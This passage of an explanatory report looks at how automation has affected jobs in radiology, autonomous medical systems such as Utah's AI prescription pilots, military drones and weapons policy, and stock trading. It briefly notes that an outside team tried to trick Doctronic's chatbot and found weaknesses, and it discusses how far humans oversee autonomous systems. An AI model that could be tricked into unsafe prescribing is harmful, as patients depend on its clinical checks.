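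The US has a smaller shortage for AI to fill. The American College of Radiology cites a federal projection that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. If reading takes up 36% of the job, AI could close that 10% gap by saving 28% of reading time. A report covered in Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) also found that the US shortage is smaller and more local than people had believed. AI could therefore begin to affect hiring in some US cities while hospitals elsewhere remain short of staff.

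But the shortage doesn't explain why AI has saved so little time, since overstretched departments have every reason to use a tool that works. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans reported, 11% more than the year before. If AI had already taken over much of the reading, that bill should have started to fall. The limits of the software and of how hospitals use it therefore explain much of the record so far. Because of the shortage, better software might not put many radiologists out of work at first.

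Budgets also contribute to the shortage. In 2025, 38% of UK departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share in 2024, and each training place had 11 applicants. The College blames financial pressure for the freezes and does not suggest that AI caused them. But a hospital that cannot hire could use AI to manage with fewer radiologists than it had planned, without anyone losing a job. Outside companies now report about 28% of UK CT scans, so their contracts would be an obvious place to save money if AI made hospital radiologists much faster.

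## Where do machines make medical decisions without a clinician?

A few medical systems give a patient a result or a treatment before any clinician has looked at the case, unlike the software in the Swedish trial, where a radiologist still read every mammogram. Implanted defibrillators have treated patients this way for decades, because a deadly heart rhythm needs treatment before a doctor could arrive. The newer systems work where there would usually be time to ask a doctor. They decide the cases that fit their rules and pass the others to a person, so their effect on staffing depends on how many cases they decide and who used to handle them.

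### Eye screening for people with diabetes

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. People with diabetes need regular screening because early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness.

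A staff member in an ordinary doctor's practice photographs both eyes. The software then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the patient also goes to a specialist. The system is not for pregnant patients or people already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it doesn't check for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

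Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company, and his colleagues published the main trial in 2018, having recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin independently graded a more detailed set of images, and the researchers could compare the system's results with the specialists' for 819 people.

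| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people it should have cleared, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the minimums the trial had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had the disease. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a missed case may be found at the next test if the patient comes back. The trial compared the software with expert graders who used better images. It did not test whether the software was more accurate than the clinicians who would otherwise have examined these patients.

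Few US practices used AI to screen for diabetic eye disease in the first years after federal regulators allowed it to work without a clinician. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 15,097 for this screening, in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The database doesn't include every test, and the billing code had existed only since 2021. Even so, AI was doing a tiny share of the screening.

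The AI eye test has probably created work for eye specialists where practices use it, since many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations. In a US trial of 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went within six months. Of the young people whose AI test was abnormal, 64% then saw a specialist. In a second trial, at a clinic in Bangladesh, specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour on days when the software screened people first, because patients it cleared did not need to see a specialist. Abràmoff worked on both trials and has a financial interest in the product. The faster rate of visits in Bangladesh could in principle lead to fewer specialists, but only where no patients were waiting to see one.

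### Normal X-rays and mammograms

In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a final report only for images it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest as usual. Oxipit first runs ChestLink on a clinic's old images, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

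Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Radiologists who reviewed the images for the study judged 429 normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink would have cleared 120 of the normal images and 10 of the abnormal ones, one of which had a critical finding. It missed under 1% of the abnormal images, while the original hospital reports had missed more than a quarter. But ChestLink was so cautious that it would also have sent 72% of the normal images to a radiologist.

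Clearing 130 of 1,529 images saves little work. At the same rate, a hypothetical hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year would clear about 4,250. If a radiologist needs one minute for each, that saves 71 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The share of work saved is smaller than the share of images cleared, because the easy cases take the least time. A clinic with healthier patients would save more, because more of its X-rays would be normal.

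Mammography screening offers a much larger saving because nearly all the women are healthy. Vara, a Berlin company, reportedly obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal mammograms on its own. Neither the certification nor its conditions are confirmed. If the software replaces one of two readers, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but if it replaces both, it would be the only check for cancer in most women.

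An earlier German study of Vara's software gives some idea of the risk. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women, more than half of whom had screening with AI support. The software labelled over half of the examinations normal, but radiologists still read them. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of these examinations for further discussion and found 20 cancers that the software alone would have missed. The software also warned radiologists about suspicious images they had first considered normal, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A programme could keep those warnings and let the software clear normal images alone, but it would have to accept some missed cancers to save time.

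### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

The best-known recent example is a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, in which an AI chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company for 12 months. The chatbot was not autonomous in its first months, despite the headlines. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as working "without physician involvement", although the article also mentions that doctors were reviewing the first prescriptions. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, still reported that AI was renewing prescriptions "without a doctor", although a doctor was then approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

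The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software handles prescription renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

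The original list had 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since reduced the list to 190 by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in one of the headache medicines.

Doctronic's own doctors, who are licensed in Utah, take the cases that the software passes on. These include patients with conflicting records or signs of a complication, and anyone who asks for a doctor. A pharmacist can also refer a renewal to them. But if the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support. Those patients presumably return to their usual doctor.

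The agreement provides for three phases:

1. A doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. This originally applied to the first 250 patients.
2. The software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients.
3. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The system would begin making decisions on its own in the second phase. A doctor would still review every case, but perhaps after the patient had started taking the pills. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the state's AI office must approve each group's move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before all of them reach that phase. Rarely prescribed groups could take a long time to qualify,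 and 250 reviewed cases can't rule out an uncommon but serious error.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results that Utah published for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. In every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

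| Software's decision | Doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Overcautious | 9 |

The six renewals in the second row matter most for safety, because without prior review the software would have sent them to a pharmacy. They weren't necessarily dangerous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor looked at these cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals, and neither would have approved the rest without more information.

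The 97% approval rate is biased upward because a second doctor re-examined only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software. Re-examining the approved cases too might have turned up objections to some of them. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, State of Utah officials said that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is fairer, although two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

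A larger problem is that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, on a small number of cases, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Another is that they judged each renewal using the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a patient's black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer would have no reason to stop a blood thinner. The review was therefore a better test of whether the software reasons sensibly from its notes than of whether the notes are complete.

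Utah has set a stricter standard for another company, Legion Health, whose programme covers psychiatric medicines. Legion's system must agree with doctors on over 98% of its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, as would its 97% after second reviews, though the two programmes may measure agreement differently.

About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and the reviewing doctors as minor to moderate risks at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The absence of serious incidents is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it can't show how safe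 the software would be alone, because doctors were checking everything.

In October, a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). Doctronic had told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that it expected to fully automate renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and the state can extend it for up to two more years.

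### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or stopped benefiting from the drug (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

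The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was only advisory. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

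The state's reply is convincing about the first phase but doesn't settle the board's main concern, which was what would happen once reviews no longer came before renewals. One weakness in the board's case is that it compares the software with a doctor who carefully reassesses the patient at each renewal. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time could be safer than current practice. The five-month results can't show whether it is, because they don't compare patients' health under the two arrangements.

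No doctor has lost work to the pilot's automation so far, since Doctronic's doctors had to review every request. Later phases could remove much of that work. Based on the five-month figures, doctors in the third phase would see about 32 to 35 of every 100 requests, made up of the 28 that the software passes on and 5–10% of the other 72. Doctronic has a strong reason to want fewer reviews, because it charged $4 per renewal at launch, and two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour would cost that much. But most Utah counties are short of primary-care doctors, so many doctors could spend the time on other patients.

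### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system to prescribe medicines that the patient has not had before. The system, an app from Nolla Health, examines photographs of a patient's face, grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. It refuses patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Patients can ask to speak to a doctor at any time, free of charge.

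HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will check the software's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, doctors will review prescriptions weekly, after they go out. After that, they will check at least a tenth each month. To reach the second stage, the software must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. A doctor chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, which suggests the earlier dispute had some effect.

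Choosing a new treatment is a bigger decision than renewing an old one, but Nolla's mistakes should usually do less harm than Doctronic's. The wrong acne cream might cause redness or peeling, and the patient can stop using it. A blood thinner renewed in error could cause fatal bleeding. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a mistake would cause more harm or be harder to undo. By that principle, prescribing acne treatments without a clinician seems more suitable for AI than renewing some of the medicines on Doctronic's list.

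Nolla could also take paying work from dermatologists. A visit typically costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month plus the medicine. Some customers will be people who would never have paid for a visit, as happened with eye screening, but others will use the app instead of seeing a dermatologist.

In October Utah also approved August AI, which will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Licensed clinicians will at first review the software's decisions in both pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

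### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. In many US clinics, an anaesthetist did this. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 and approved it in 2013 after an appeal, but it left the market in 2016.

The doctor and nurse performing the procedure set the rate at which the Sedasys machine delivered a sedative. The machine then measured the patient's oxygen, breathing and heart activity, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient didn't respond or showed signs of too much sedation, it reduced or stopped the drug without anyone's approval. In a trial of 1,000 patients published in 2011, those sedated by the machine had fewer problems with low oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by a doctor and nurse. The trial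 did not compare the machine with an anaesthetist.

Anaesthetists strongly opposed Sedasys, and people often blame them for its failure. Their objections probably contributed to the conditions the FDA imposed. Clinics could use the machine only to give fairly healthy adults light to moderate sedation during the two types of examination, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. The last condition was medically sound, because a patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. But it also made it harder for clinics to save money, because they still needed the person the machine was supposed to replace.

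The way insurers paid for sedation made the problem worse. News reports put the cost of Sedasys at about $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with as much as $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But insurers often paid the anaesthetist separately, while the clinic had to cover the machine out of its own fee for the procedure. Much of the saving therefore went to insurers, and a clinic could lose money by choosing the cheaper option. Many doctors also preferred to sedate patients more deeply than Sedasys allowed.

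The conditions of use and the payment system explain more of the machine's failure than Johnson & Johnson's cost-cutting or opposition from anaesthetists, because together they left most clinics with little to gain from buying it. Johnson & Johnson was cutting costs across its medical-device business in 2016, which helps explain why it gave up on the machine that year, but not why only a handful of hospitals had adopted it in the three years before. Opposition from anaesthetists is also only a partial explanation, since a hospital with a large enough financial incentive could have overruled them.

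## Have drones and automated weapons reduced the number of people in military work?

Armed forces, unlike the clinics that turned down Sedasys, have bought many machines that save little labour. They mainly wanted aircraft that could watch a place all day without risking a crew, or weapons that react faster than a person can. The effect on staffing has differed between piloting, air defence and intelligence work.

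### The people behind an unmanned patrol

The MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper are US drones that carry cameras and missiles. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2020), an audit for Congress, explains that a pilot on the ground flies the aircraft while a second person operates its sensors. The Air Force therefore calls them remotely piloted aircraft. A person still does most of the pilot's job.

The Air Force counts staff per patrol. A patrol keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock, which takes four aircraft because the others are flying to or from the area or undergoing maintenance. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and *Consolidating the Revolution*, a presentation by a retired Air Force general (Deptula 2017), break down the total staff per patrol as follows.

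| Part of the operation | CSIS | Deptula |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control, in the United States | 49 | 54 |
| Launch and recovery, at an overseas base | 59 | 61 |
| Analysis of video and intercepted signals | Not counted | 95 |
| Total | 108 | 210 |

Other Air Force figures range from about 170 to 180 people per patrol. One reason the number is so high is that mission control needs ten pilots to keep one seat filled, because the Air Force limits flying hours and requires rest between shifts. Each pilot averages about 17 of the week's 168 hours at the controls. Even this left too little time for training and leave, and in 2017 the Air Force adopted a policy of giving squadrons regular breaks from combat, which requires more crews for the same number of patrols.

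A second group of pilots at the overseas base handles takeoff and landing by direct radio link, because a satellite signal takes more than half a second to reach the aircraft and return, which is too slow for a manual landing. Most of the other people at the base are mechanics, since taking the pilot out of an aircraft doesn't reduce the work of servicing its engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* counts 61 maintainers in CSIS's total of 108 people.

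CSIS leaves out the analysts because a crewed aircraft with the same cameras would produce the same amount of video. That is reasonable for comparing two aircraft, but drones stay in the air longer, so they produce more video to watch. The high-flying Global Hawk drone needed about 260 people per patrol, including about 160 imagery analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*.

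### Why drones added pilots

Drones lowered the personnel cost of each hour of surveillance. CSIS found that a Predator's annual personnel costs were similar to an F-16 fighter's, but the Predator flew so many more hours that its cost per hour was much lower than that of crewed surveillance aircraft. At their peak, Predators and Reapers flew 1,300 to 1,500 hours a year per aircraft, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800.

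Commanders used the saving to get more surveillance. Deptula counts 5 patrols in 2004 and 65 in 2014. At 210 people per patrol, the number of people needed rose from about 1,000 to nearly 14,000. By 2017 the two types of drone were flying 385,000 hours a year, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft. Crewed aircraft kept flying too, and the U-2 spy plane's hours held steady between 2010 and 2017 while more Global Hawks, which do similar work, entered service.

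CSIS therefore concludes that drones added to the force instead of replacing crewed aircraft and their staff. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the study, though a finding that its products saved no staff does not obviously benefit the company. The figures can't show whether, without drones, commanders would have demanded more crewed aircraft or managed with fewer aircraft. An Air Force official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said in 2013 that the service could meet at most 66% of commanders' requests, so any staff saved by drones could have been put to work on the unmet requests.

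Before the Predator retired in 2018, the Air Force had more pilots for its two attack drones than for any category of crewed aircraft, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). Yet in September 2019, a fifth of drone pilot positions and 28% of sensor operator positions were unfilled.

The work also became open to people with less training. By some estimates, a drone pilot costs 95% less to train than the pilot of a crewed aircraft. The Army's version of the Predator takes off and lands automatically, and its operator steers by pointing and clicking. The Army therefore lets enlisted soldiers fly it, while the Air Force let only officers fly its Reaper drones.

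### One operator, several drones

The Air Force has long wanted one pilot to supervise several aircraft. According to an estimate in Deptula's presentation, 50 patrols need 570 pilots if each pilot controls one aircraft, including 70 for aircraft in transit. The patrols would need 250 pilots if each could control up to four aircraft, and 150 if half the patrols were also automated.

That would cut 420 pilots, nearly three-quarters of the total, but only about eight of the 210 people Deptula counts for each patrol, or 4%. Automatic take-off and landing would cut another six by making the overseas flight crews unnecessary. To shrink the workforce substantially, the Air Force would have to automate maintenance or analysis.

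The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine cost as little as a few hundred dollars and need little long-term maintenance because most never come back. A crew is typically two to four people, including a pilot and someone who prepares the drones and their explosives. Crews work near the front and don't need an overseas base or a satellite link. But each crew usually controls one drone at a time on a flight lasting minutes, so covering a long front takes thousands of crews. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. Drones have helped it hold positions with fewer infantry, so they do replace some soldiers, but the drone crews are themselves a large new group of soldiers.

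Swarms, in which drones coordinate their own movements, could reduce the number of operators much further. The US Navy has launched 33 small Coyote drones in 40 seconds and flown them as a group, and a Pentagon research programme aimed for swarms of up to 250. These projects provide little evidence of how many people an army would need to use swarms every day. The number of drones one operator can handle is limited unless the drones need no human attention. If each drone needs two minutes of attention during a 20-minute flight, one operator can handle ten at most, and fewer if several need attention at once.

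In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who was responsible for the Air Force's drone capabilities, described a future in which one pilot oversees a fleet of drones that largely fly themselves. A person would still decide on air strikes.

### Why air defences fire automatically

Air defence became more automated decades ago because it leaves so little time to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, is a last resort against missiles that other defences have missed. It can hit them at about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers it in under two. The pilots in Fitts's experiments needed an average of 1.55 seconds just to start moving a control, so a person who had to identify the missile and approve each burst would often be too late.

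Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, works at longer range and has more time for each target, but many targets may arrive at once. If a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 80 seconds to respond. If ten arrive together, the crew has eight seconds for each. Aegis therefore has modes in which it can fire at anything that meets conditions the crew has set.

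In such a mode, people make their main decisions before the attack, choosing when to switch the mode on, which directions it covers and what counts as a threat. During the attack they can still stop the system, but they may have only a second or two. This is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units using the Patriot, a system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated the system's performance and published a summary of its classified report.

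The Patriot's software had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The crew saw these conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. They had two main ways of checking them:

- The system sent a coded radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself. A friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the board found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.
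- The crew could compare what they saw with information from other units. But the links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships were poor, and a battery could be largely on its own. In some cases even its connection to its own headquarters was weak.

The summary doesn't include the number of seconds the crews had. If the icon correctly showed an anti-radiation missile, they had very few, and waiting to check could have killed them. This left them little opportunity to cross-check the classification, and any evidence against it had to come from equipment that often failed.

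The board also criticised how the Army used the system. Operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which encourages automation bias. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missiles to engage and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

Those numbers make even a rare error dangerous. The Patriots engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven targets were friendly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same proportion, 18% of engagements, and calls it unacceptable. The two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, so a test that measured only how often the software misclassified passing aircraft would have made it look very safe.

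According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied". Giving them more authority without retraining them might not have helped.

The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the identification equipment, improve the links between units and consider safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. The board did not recommend removing the automatic mode, and it judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully.

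Automatic firing has changed who decides to fire more than how many people are needed. A Patriot battery still needs dozens of soldiers to move it, supply power, reload the launchers and make repairs. The software took over much of the firing decision from the few people at the control station, and the board's remedy was to give some of it back to them.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

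The most striking claim of a staff saving comes from intelligence work. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, including drone video. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, later helped develop a version for choosing targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines that work.

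The Maven Smart System gathers images from satellites and other sensors and marks possible targets for analysts to review. It then passes a proposed target to the officers who must approve the strike, to the unit that will fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Without it, soldiers do much of this by hand, moving information between separate systems.

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in the country's history. The corps used about 20 people and the earlier cell more than 2,000, which would be a reduction of about 99%.

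The study is based on interviews conducted between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. It gives no source for the comparison and does not explain how performance was measured. The study is about how the military and its contractors built the system, so it mentions the staffing figure only in passing and not as the result of an experiment.

The two numbers may also cover different groups. The 20 people worked in the corps's targeting cell, while the 2,000 may include staff who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and their engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. If the new cell depended on 100 of these engineers, counting them would lower the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The count also omits the people who operate the satellites and drones that supply the images.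 Exercises also differ from war, where a cell may have to work for months against an enemy who is trying to hide.

Even with these omissions, a large saving is plausible, because much of targeting is finding images and passing messages, which software does quickly. An early assessment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, predicted that Maven's original work on drone video would not save enough in salaries to cover its cost of about $70 million, though it described the project as worthwhile for other reasons. Neither account reports what happened to the analysts. The Army may have moved them to other work, as hospitals could do with radiologists.

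The recognition software was also less reliable than people. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports tests in which it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts. Newer versions may do better. Probasco found that soldiers sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed its accuracy falling. Noticing this requires people who can still recognise the targets themselves.

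Army leaders hope to use the saving to strike faster. Their goal is to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to examine every target. A person would still approve each strike, but might have time to check little more than whether the system's description looked reasonable.

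### What "human judgment" requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. When the Pentagon issued this version, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

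The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human involvement after someone activates it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve weapons that select their own targets, both before development and before use, but it exempts supervised systems, such as Phalanx and Aegis, that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

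The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, but it sets no minimum number of people, unlike the rule that requires two pilots in an airliner. That judgment could come from ten officers examining one target, or from one officer approving the conditions under which a hundred drones will attack, so the requirement doesn't protect any particular number of jobs.

The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

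Congress may put the main requirement into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require appropriate human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed with this requirement, a future defence secretary could not remove it just by rewriting the directive. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what such judgment would involve. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

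### Nuclear weapons

The same bill would explicitly forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Existing law is weaker because it only states a policy. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Speed is also a weaker argument for automating nuclear launch decisions than for automating air defence. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, whereas Phalanx has only seconds to respond. Half an hour is very short for such a decision, but a person can still make it in that time. The United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines, which could retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to launch before it is sure. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start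 a war that nobody could stop, so saving a few minutes would have to bring a very large benefit to justify even a small increase in that risk.

### Is autonomy a military necessity?

Supporters of more autonomy argue that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The White House memorandum calls for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Supporters also point out that an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, which makes the drone useless if it needs permission to fire. In UN talks in 2018, the US government also argued that autonomous weapons might strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

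By 2022, about 30 countries and 165 campaign groups had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that act without a human decision. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch has argued that such weapons violate the principles of humanity and the public conscience, which a clause of the 1899 Hague Convention invokes. Opponents of a ban reply that this clause has never been used to prohibit a weapon, and that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain accountable for it.

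Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hurried revision of the directive could endanger US troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Patriot shootings support his concern about testing, because the Army had not prepared the software for some of the conditions in Iraq. They are weaker evidence for human control, because people were at the controls in both cases and the aircraft were still shot down.

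The two sides agree most on missile defence, where the target is a machine and a person is too slow, and least on attacks against people. Jamming is the hardest case, but it doesn't always require a weapon that chooses its own target. An operator can select a particular vehicle while the link to the drone still works, and software can guide the drone for the last few hundred metres. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. The dispute is about sending a drone to search an area and attack whatever matches a description, when nobody has seen the target.

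Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The June memorandum also bars AI companies from withdrawing a model from military use on their own, even if they have safety concerns.

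## What happened to people in finance when machines took over trading and credit decisions?

Finance is probably the sector in which machines most often act without anyone reviewing the case first. Trading firms let their programs do this all day. Orders arrive as data, prices can change within a thousandth of a second, and no rule requires a person to approve each trade. The effect on jobs has varied. Exchanges lost most of their floor traders, but bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after cash machines arrived, and software that looks for money laundering has created work for people.

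### The end of the trading floor

In the 1990s, a customer who wanted to trade shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) usually relied on a broker on the exchange floor. The broker walked over to the crowd trading that share and negotiated. Each share also had a specialist, a dealer who matched buyers with sellers and used the firm's own money when there were no buyers or no sellers. The broker Kenny Polcari recalls in *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (Levine, 2013) that he read the crowd to decide how aggressively to trade.

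A computer can match orders without reading a crowd. It ranks them by price, then by time of arrival. If one seller offers 200 shares at $20.00 and another offers 300 at $20.01, an order to buy 400 at the best available price takes all 200 at $20.00 and 200 at $20.01. Market-making programs took over the specialist's other task. Such a program might offer to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01, earning two cents on each share it buys and then sells at those prices. It adjusts both prices as the market moves.

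In *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told senators that people had handled most share trading a decade earlier, but automated systems now executed nearly all orders. The number of people on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) floor fell over the same period. The table combines figures from Levine, Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) and Markets Media.

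| Year | People on the NYSE floor |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 5,500 |
| About 2000 | 3,000 |
| 2010 | 1,500 |
| 2013 | 700 (traders only) |
| 2020 | 500 (estimate) |

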